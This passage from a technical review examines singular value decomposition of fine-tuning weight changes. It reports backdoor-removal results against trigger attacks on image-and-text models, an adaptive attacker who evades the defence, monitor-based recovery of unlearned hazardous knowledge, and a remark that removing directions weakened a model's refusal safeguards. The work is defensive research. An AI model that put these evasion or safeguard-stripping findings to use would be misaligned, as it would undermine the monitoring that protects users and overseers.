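3. Find the directions in the suspect set that have no close match in the reference set.
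4. Remove the part of ΔW that reads those directions.

The third step uses principal angles, which compare two subspaces as wholes. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already found, and later angles follow the same rule. For example, the plane spanned by the x and y axes and the plane spanned by the x and z axes have principal angles of 0°, because both contain the x axis, and 90°, the angle between the y and z axes.

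To compute the angles, let the columns of V_s and V_r be the suspect and reference directions. Then

V_sᵀV_r = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θₖ) Qᵀ.

The columns of V_sP are the suspect directions that go with each angle. Yang and colleagues collect those with angles above 50° in a matrix D and set

W_new = W_tuned − ΔW D Dᵀ.

For an input along a removed direction d, W_new d = W_base d, so the layer produces the same output as it did before fine-tuning.

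The removed directions are usually mixtures of several singular components. For example, a delta might have strengths 3 and 1 and read directions (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. If the reference set contains x but not y, the method removes y. This removes half of each component's energy, or 5 of the delta's 10 units in total, but neither component disappears entirely.

The reference model doesn't need full training, because its leading directions stabilize quickly. The directions flagged using a reference model trained for two steps had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those flagged using a fully trained clean model.

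The next table gives the results for each attack. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. Question scores are percentages. Both are for images without a trigger, and each pair shows the score before and after removal.

| Attack and trigger | Attack success | LLaVA captions | LLaVA questions | Qwen captions | Qwen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
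| BadNet: patch of noise | 92–100% → 0% | 121.5 → 125.9 | 76.9 → 77.5 | 70.9 → 71.6 | 84.2 → 80.0 |
| Blended: faint Hello Kitty picture | 96–99% → 0% | 130.0 → 131.8 | 67.8 → 65.5 | 67.9 → 70.0 | 83.6 → 86.0 |
| WaNet: slight warping | 96–100% → 0% | 121.5 → 126.2 | 76.1 → 79.7 | 68.0 → 69.8 | 84.9 → 84.6 |
| ISSBA: invisible pattern | 98–100% → 0% | 126.7 → 125.1 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 66.0 → 64.9 | 83.1 → 84.8 |
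| TrojVLM: patch | 100% → 0% | 107.7 → 130.1 | 75.4 → 76.7 | 79.2 → 74.1 | 83.7 → 81.3 |
| VLOOD: patch | 82–100% → 0% | 117.4 → 121.8 | 70.2 → 61.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 85.3 → 84.6 |

The attacks failed completely after removal in all 24 combinations. Each combination was tested on 512 images, so the true success rates are probably below 0.6%. Clean scores rose in 15 combinations, and the largest drop was about 9 points. Removal also cut the success of both attacks tested from 100% to zero when the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA, including the language model.

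### Which directions the backdoor needed

An edit might disable a backdoor just by weakening the update. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which directions to remove from the LLaVA caption models. Their own method removed between three and seven directions, which held 3–15% of the update's energy. When they instead removed the same number of directions at random from the leading subspace, average attack success ranged from 37% to 71% across the six attacks, and single runs ranged from 0% to 100%. This suggests the result depended on whether the random choice included the important directions.

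They also removed the same number of directions but chose those that best matched the clean reference. This removed more energy (10–26%) than their own selection did, but three attacks still succeeded 72–93% of the time, and caption scores fell for five of the six models. The amount of energy removed therefore can't explain why their own selection worked. The truncation experiment on AuditBench lacked this kind of control.

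The removed directions were necessary for the attack but not sufficient, because a model that kept only those directions had a low attack success rate. For WaNet and ISSBA, removing the directions shared with clean training also stopped the attack, though it lowered the caption score by 11 points. These backdoors seem to have depended on both groups of directions, like the two components with a threshold of 5.

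The backdoors were not simply the strongest components. When the method compared only the three leading directions, several attacks kept high success rates, but comparing ten was enough to counter all of them. The singular values of the backdoored updates were also nearly identical to those of a clean update, so a detector using only singular values would have had little basis for distinguishing them. Similarly, Zhong and Raghunathan found a backdoor in the twelfth direction of its matrix.

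The method flagged some directions even in models without a backdoor, so a flagged direction is not proof of one. Removing the flagged directions from the clean LLaVA models raised the caption score from 125.2 to 133.1 but lowered the question score from 71.0 to 66.9. Since the caption score rose even without a backdoor, the higher caption scores in the table may not come from removing the backdoor. Removing directions foreign to a briefly trained reference may instead undo some overfitting.

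An attacker who knows the method can penalise any part of the update that the clean reference doesn't share. Against this attack, the usual 50° threshold left attack success rates above 91% over a wide range of penalties. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced them to zero with little loss in clean scores, but a defender would have to know to lower it. At still higher penalties, the backdoor itself stopped working.

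Yang and colleagues also tried to restore the backdoor by training the cleaned models on poisoned examples. Attack success rose much more slowly than in models cleaned by pruning, where it returned to high rates with as few as 50 examples. It still rose, so the existing backdoor needed the removed directions, but another backdoor could work without them.

### Was the knowledge erased or only blocked?

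Removing components can also test whether unlearning deletes knowledge or just stops the model from using it. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) treats it as known that backpropagation, the usual way of computing training updates, tends to disable unwanted capabilities instead of removing them. If so, removing the part of the weight change that disables the knowledge should let the model use it again.

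To test whether knowledge survives unlearning, orthogonalising activations is better than ablating components of ΔW. Ablation partly restores the weights of the base model, which still has the knowledge, so any recovered knowledge might come from those weights. Orthogonalisation restores no weights and uses only a few directions, which can't hold the answers to a whole benchmark, so the knowledge that returns must have survived in the unlearned model.

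Zhong and Raghunathan removed the directions their monitor had flagged in Zephyr-RMU, one of their unlearned models. The table shows percentage scores on multiple-choice tests of the two erased subjects and on three tests of general ability.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 72.8 | 28.8 |
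| After unlearning | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 72.8 | 25.1 |
| After removing directions | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 | 72.8 | 25.6 |

Unlearning had lowered the model's biology score by 32.5 points, and the removal restored 25 of them, or 76.92%. This figure is a share of the loss, although the paper describes it as a share of the model's original performance. The recovery in computer security was 38.61%. Both figures come from a setting in which the monitor also flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. With the usual settings, the recovery was only about 26% in biology and 20% in computer security.

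Much of the biology knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The amount recovered is only a lower limit on how much survived, because other directions may still have been blocking more of it. For the same reason, the weaker recovery in computer security doesn't prove that the model had lost more there. Zhong and Raghunathan don't report a test with random directions, which would show whether any similar disturbance restores some knowledge. But the three general scores hardly moved, so the edit didn't improve answers in general. It also didn't undo the small loss in mathematics that came with the unlearning.

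The result was very different for the WHP model, which its developers had trained on altered facts about Harry Potter. Before the removal, when asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, the model described a character from a "Harry Huggins" story. Afterwards, it named Harry Potter and described a spider-like creature, but it gave R. L. Stine as the author and said the creature came from a planet called Hexaria.

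Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that training on false facts changes what the model believes at a deeper level. That is plausible, because an edit can remove a signal that blocks an answer but can't supply a correct answer that training has overwritten. However, the evidence is one printed example, without a score over many questions. The correct facts may also still be in the model, blocked by weaker components or by changes in matrices that the monitor doesn't decompose. The model may even have made up the planet in that example after the edit disturbed its activations.

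Removing directions also weakened the safeguards of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that its training, too, had blocked abilities without erasing them.

### Scaling down intruder dimensions

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, an effect called forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* links much of this loss in LoRA models to intruder dimensions. These are singular vectors of the whole fine-tuned matrix, rather than of ΔW, whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the pre-trained matrix is below a chosen threshold.

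In RoBERTa-base, a small language model, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting across learning rates and training epochs. The correlation was weaker in Llama-2 7B, at 0.59. The number of intruder dimensions had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on the new task in either model.

To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, the researchers took the strongest one in each matrix and changed its strength:

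W = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Here λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged and λ = 0 removes the intruder. Forgetting is the increase in the model's loss on text like its pre-training data. The table gives results for Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on mathematics or code with adapters of different ranks. Accuracy changes are relative to the unedited fine-tuned model's score, so −15% means a loss of 15% of that score, not 15 percentage points.

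| Task and adapter rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| Mathematics, 64 | −5.8% | −29.1% | +0.3% | −14.2% |
| Mathematics, 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% | +0.5% | −15.5% |
| Code, 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% | −0.1% | −13.2% |
| Code, 64 | −5.0% | −12.7% | +0.3% | −4.3% |
| Code, 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% | −0.9% | −7.0% |

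Scaling the intruder dimensions down slightly reduced forgetting and barely affected performance on the new task. Stronger scaling was less selective, particularly for the rank-16 mathematics adapter. The same happened in RoBERTa. At λ = 0.1, close to complete removal, accuracy fell by 3.3% to 18.7%. The intruder dimensions therefore contribute to performance on the new task as well as causing forgetting.

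The researchers also scaled down neighbouring singular vectors of similar strength that came from the pre-trained matrix. This increased forgetting, so shrinking just any large component doesn't produce the benefit.

Removing an intruder isn't the same as removing a component of ΔW. Because u and v are singular vectors of the whole matrix, the intruder's strength is

σ = uᵀW_base v + uᵀΔW v,

and the edit removes both parts. The RoBERTa adapters of rank 1 show how much the difference can matter. Each of their weight deltas has only one component, so ablating it everywhere would restore the pre-trained weights and eliminate all the forgetting. Scaling the intruders to a tenth of their strength eliminated only 10–36% of it. One reason may be that some matrices had no intruder to scale. Another is that the edit also removes some of the pre-trained weights, which would itself harm the model's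 predictions.

### From groups to single components

The experiments differ in what they removed and how selective the effect was.

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Effect on the target | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored image-and-text models | Groups of mixed read directions, from ΔW | Attack success fell to 0% | Clean scores mostly stable, with a loss of about 9 points in one case |
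| Zephyr-RMU | Flagged written directions, from activations | 77% of lost biology score returned | General scores nearly unchanged |
| WHP | Flagged written directions, from activations | Book title returned, false details remained | No scores reported |
| Intruder dimensions | Up to one component per matrix, scaled down in the fine-tuned weights | Less forgetting | Little loss of accuracy with mild scaling, up to 19% near complete removal |

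Only the backdoor experiment eliminated a behaviour, and it did so by removing a group of directions chosen by comparison with clean training. The intruder experiment came closest to testing single components within a matrix, but it changed many matrices at once. In the printed examples from the unlearned models, Zhong and Raghunathan removed two or three directions together.

No published study appears to have removed the components of a language model's ΔW one by one and measured how each removal affected several behaviours. The number of tests may be one reason. Llama-2 7B has 224 attention and MLP matrices, so testing the 20 strongest components of each would require 4,480 edited models.

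Researchers could save computation by estimating the effects before removing any components. If G is the gradient of a behaviour's score with respect to a weight matrix, removing component i changes the score by approximately −σᵢuᵢᵀGvᵢ. One gradient calculation per behaviour would give an estimate for every component, and researchers could then test the most promising ones by removing them. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so it could fail for a dominant component or a behaviour with a sharp threshold.

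How well removal works can depend greatly on the kind of unit removed. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* found that disabling selected weights worked "dramatically better" than disabling whole neurons for removing unwanted capabilities. Singular components might also be too coarse, or a behaviour might be spread across several components that must be removed together.

The AuditBench adapters would be good for testing the effect of removing a single component, because the first component dominates most matrices in at least some of them. Researchers have kept that component and discarded the rest, but they have not reported removing it and keeping the rest. Removing it from one matrix at a time, then from all of them, and repeating AuditBench's behavioural tests would show whether an adapter's quirk depends on it.

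## Does a singular component correspond to one behaviour?

Removing components one at a time would be most informative if each carried a single behaviour, but SVD doesn't guarantee this. It chooses each component to capture as much of the remaining weight change as possible, with input and output directions perpendicular to those of the other components, and doesn't take behaviour into account. If a fine-tune teaches two behaviours whose directions aren't perpendicular, the components can't match both.

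### Two behaviours, two mixtures

Suppose a fine-tune teaches two behaviours of equal strength. The first responds to the input direction a₁ and writes b₁, and the second responds to a₂ and writes b₂:

ΔW = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ.

All four vectors have length one, and a₁ is perpendicular to a₂. But b₁ and b₂ are only 60° apart, so b₁·b₂ = ½. Such an overlap is plausible because, for example, refusing a dangerous request and declining to give legal advice might both push the model towards "Sorry".

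The written directions are the eigenvectors of ΔWΔWᵀ, which here equals b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by b₁ + b₂ gives 1.5(b₁ + b₂), and multiplying it by b₁ − b₂ gives 0.5(b₁ − b₂). The components are therefore:

- Component 1 has strength √1.5 ≈ 1.225, reads (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and writes (b₁ + b₂)/√3.
- Component 2 has strength √0.5 ≈ 0.707, reads (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and writes b₁ − b₂.

Component 1 holds what the two behaviours share, and their differences are in component 2. Texts that strongly activate component 1 would include examples of both behaviours, which may be one reason for the mixed labels in the audit of chat models.

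The table shows how far the layer's output moves along b₁ and b₂ for each input, measured by dot products.

| Part of ΔW kept | Input a₁, along b₁ | Input a₁, along b₂ | Input a₂, along b₁ | Input a₂, along b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Component 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Component 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

After truncation to rank 1, both inputs produce the same output, ½(b₁ + b₂), so the layer no longer distinguishes the two situations. Truncation might still appear to preserve both behaviours if each is tested only on its own inputs, because each keeps 0.75 of its strength there. Ablating component 1 instead leaves each behaviour with 0.25 of its strength, so neither edit removes one behaviour and keeps the other.

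This weight change has a stable rank of 1.33, within the range of most matrices in the AuditBench adapter. A low stable rank therefore doesn't show that the first component carries only one behaviour, such as a quirk without its concealment.

### When the components separate

Now let the behaviours have strengths s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the larger, and let c = b₁·b₂ be their overlap. The angle θ between the first read direction and a₁ satisfies

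tan 2θ = 2s₁s₂c / (s₁² − s₂²).

If the written directions are perpendicular (c = 0) and the strengths differ, θ is zero and SVD recovers both behaviours exactly. If the strengths are equal, θ is 45° for any positive overlap, so even with b₁ and b₂ 89° apart, the components would be the sum and difference of the two behaviours. A slight difference in strength may not reduce θ much. With strengths of 1.05 and 1 and an overlap of 0.1, the first read direction is still 32° from a₁.

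When one behaviour is much stronger than the other, the first component can match the stronger behaviour closely even if the second component is still a mixture. In the 60° example, if the first behaviour is three times as strong as the second, the first written direction is only 3° from b₁. Truncating to rank 1 then keeps nearly all of the stronger behaviour and about 30% of the weaker one. The second written direction has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 33° from b₂.

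Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so large overlaps may be uncommon. But in the long tail of a full fine-tune, the directions have such similar strengths that even tiny overlaps can mix them thoroughly.

A weight change can also have fewer components than behaviours. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Suppose three equally strong behaviours read perpendicular directions and write three directions in one plane, 120° apart. The weight change then has only two components. Both are 1.225 times as strong as each behaviour, and their written directions can be any perpendicular pair in the plane.

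### Report the span when strengths are close

The same freedom arises when two behaviours are equally strong and their directions are perpendicular on both sides, in which case the formula for θ becomes 0/0. Such a tie can blend two subjects in a component's word list. The weight change still determines the plane spanned by the two written directions and the plane spanned by the two read directions.

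Analysts should therefore group components with similar singular values and describe the group's span. For example, they might report that a backdoor lies within the span of components 5 to 9, without attributing it to component 7. Truncation should stop at a clear gap between singular values, because cutting between tied values keeps an arbitrary part of the group's span. Yang and colleagues compared whole subspaces when removing backdoors, which largely avoided this problem.

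Repeating the fine-tuning with another random seed is a useful check. Two fine-tunes of the same base model usually keep its coordinates, so we can compare their singular directions directly and use principal angles to compare the subspaces those directions span. If a subspace recurs but the individual directions don't, only the subspace is worth interpreting.

Components can mix behaviours even when they agree between seeds. In the 60° example, the singular values 1.225 and 0.707 are far apart, so retraining with a little noise would give nearly the same two components each time, and both would still be mixtures.

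### Weighting the decomposition by the inputs

Plain SVD ranks components by strength alone, regardless of which inputs occur. An alternative is to choose the rank-k matrix M that best reproduces the layer's average output change. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs, called their second-moment matrix. The average squared error is then

E‖(ΔW − M)x‖² = tr[(ΔW − M)C(ΔW − M)ᵀ] = ‖(ΔW − M)C^(1/2)‖²,

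where the last norm is the Frobenius norm. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice comes from the SVD of ΔW C^(1/2). Keeping its first k components and multiplying the result on the right by C^(−1/2) gives M. If inputs point equally in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and the method reduces to plain SVD.

*LatentLLM* (2025) uses this weighting to compress whole weight matrices, and *GlowQ* (2026) uses it to correct the errors from storing weights at low precision. The written directions of the weighted decomposition are the main axes along which the fine-tune changes the layer's output on the chosen data, and they remain perpendicular to one another. The read directions may no longer be perpendicular, but their responses are uncorrelated over the data if the inputs average to zero.

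In the 60° example with equal strengths, suppose 90% of inputs are a₁ and 10% are a₂. The weighted matrix is

√0.9 b₁a₁ᵀ + √0.1 b₂a₂ᵀ.

The strengths now have a ratio of 3 to 1, so the first written direction is 3° from b₁, as before. With equal numbers of both inputs, the written directions are again the sum and difference of the two behaviours' directions. The weighting separated the behaviours only because one was more common in the data.

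Weighting therefore ranks behaviours lower the rarer they are in the data. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one input in 10,000, weighting divides the strength of its term by 100. If the data contain no triggers, the backdoor may disappear from the leading components, so an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has good reason to prefer plain SVD.

The method also needs enough representative data. Parkina and Rakhuba (2025), in *COALA*, calculate that 100 texts of 2,048 tokens give an input matrix of about 10.9 gigabytes for one layer of Llama 3 8B. Processing the matrix in pieces solves the memory problem. But with too few texts, C may have no inverse, the best M may not be unique, and the result can overfit the sample.

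To remedy this, they add the penalty μ‖ΔW − M‖² to the error (they apply it to whole weight matrices). A large μ brings the solution back towards plain SVD. Their bound on how far a small penalty can move the solution grows as the squared singular values on either side of the cut get closer together. Ties are therefore still a problem when the inputs are weighted.

*Delta Decompression for MoE-based LLMs Compression* (2025) applies input weighting to weight differences, but within one model, whose layers contain several parallel MLP blocks called experts. It also aims to compress the model, so it offers little evidence on whether weighting makes the components of a fine-tune easier to interpret.

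### Behaviours spread over several matrices

Even if every matrix separated perfectly, one behaviour could appear as several components. Suppose a fine-tune makes an early layer write a direction d when it reads a trigger a, and makes a later layer write a refusal b when it reads d:

ΔW₁ = daᵀ and ΔW₂ = bdᵀ.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse when a trigger appears, and SVD returns one component for each of the two matrices it changed. The first component marks the trigger, and the second produces a refusal when that mark is present. Removing either would stop the behaviour, although neither contains all of it. In a real update, the two components could rank very differently by singular value, for example first in one matrix and twelfth in the other, so matching components by rank would fail to connect them.

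The later layer may not have changed. If the base model already refused whenever the residual stream contained d, fine-tuning would only need to add daᵀ, and ΔW would not show the refusal step.

### Methods that learn their own units

Parameter decomposition searches for parts of a network that work as units, without requiring them to be perpendicular. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025), each component can span the whole network. The method selects the most influential components for each input and trains them to reproduce the network's output. A penalty on the total rank across layers discourages needlessly complicated components. One component can hold a mechanism that spans several layers, but every component takes as much memory as the original network.

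*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. A small learned function predicts how much each piece matters for a given input. Training weakens the pieces it predicts are unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the network's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but it splits mechanisms that span layers, so someone still has to group the pieces afterwards.

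The successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging ways to weaken the unimportant pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and compares it to an SVD that allows extra components and accounts for their effects later in the network. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 were active at each token position.

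Many of the pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text. One piece of a query matrix was active on certain linking verbs and, together with a piece of a key matrix, detected "it" followed by such a verb. Neither piece carried out this behaviour alone. Bushnaq and colleagues also altered the model's predictions of emoticons by changing the direction that another piece wrote.

The decomposition is far from exact, however. Keeping only the pieces judged important for each input raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output also changed drastically when the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps. Even a learned rank-one piece can carry more than one behaviour, since some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when their dot product with the input was positive and the other when it was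 negative.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition reflects the model's mechanisms. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), links each piece of a weight matrix to a recurring pattern in the activations. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the later layers.

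The comparison of ASPD and VPD used one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model saw four texts that activated one piece of a matrix and a fifth that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the three matrices, in that order, the language model was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time with ASPD's pieces, and 37%, 20% and 22% with VPD's. The comparison may understate VPD, which was designed for whole models, but it raises doubts about how well VPD scales.

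Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into pieces. They scored the connection between two pieces in different matrices by taking the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads, then multiplying it by a measure of their joint activity. Analysts could calculate a similar score for singular components of ΔW. In one GPT-2 small attention head, removing a pair of query and key pieces largely suppressed a known attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name.

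ASPD doesn't require its pieces to add up to the original matrix, which is a drawback for studying weight changes. If an analyst applied it unmodified to ΔW, the pieces could reproduce the change's effect on the training texts but miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in those texts.

A method called ROTATE finds directions without using any texts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) start from one neuron's weight vector and look for nearby directions that give a few tokens very high scores and most others scores near the average. After finding a direction, they exclude its highest-scoring tokens and repeat the search, 50 times in all. The directions don't have to be perpendicular to one another.

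The test covered 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each direction and wrote texts that did or didn't match the description. The matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the non-matching texts for 46–71% of directions, depending on the layer, compared with 17–25% for the random baseline. The descriptions were therefore informative but often wrong. The method favours directions that project to readable words, so it could miss others that affect behaviour.

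None of these experiments decomposed a fine-tuning weight change. Bushnaq et al. and Cao et al. suggest doing so as future work, while Avrahamy et al. studied neurons in complete models.

The pseudonymous blog post *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It decomposed the supervised fine-tuning update of a 13-billion-parameter model. In the fifth layer's down-projection, the first written direction had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a direction previously found to track an authoritative register. VPD kept 93 of 128 components active in that layer, which bigsnarfdude takes as evidence that this one direction requires many components. But the VPD figure can't show how many components the SVD direction contains, because it comes from a different matrix in the layer and from the full fine-tuned weights, and the VPD run stopped after less than a quarter of its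 planned steps.

### What SVD can do without pure components

Unlike the learned methods, SVD needs no training or example texts, and it always returns the same components, apart from their signs and any ties between singular values. bigsnarfdude reports that the SVD took 20 minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas Cao and colleagues trained each of their decompositions on two billion tokens.

Zhong and Raghunathan call their approach much more coarse-grained than stochastic parameter decomposition, because their method assumes that singular vectors are the right directions, can't handle superposition and doesn't fully account for mechanisms. They recommend it as a low-overhead addition to other monitoring tools.

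Monitoring also depends less on pure components than labelling or removal does. In the 60° example, suppose the first behaviour is common in ordinary traffic and the second is a backdoor. Both move the output by 0.866 along the first written direction, so a monitor with a range calibrated on the common behaviour would miss the backdoor there. Along the second written direction, the common behaviour moves the output by +0.5 and the backdoor by −0.5, so a monitor that tracks both ends of both directions could flag the trigger, even though neither component corresponds to the backdoor.
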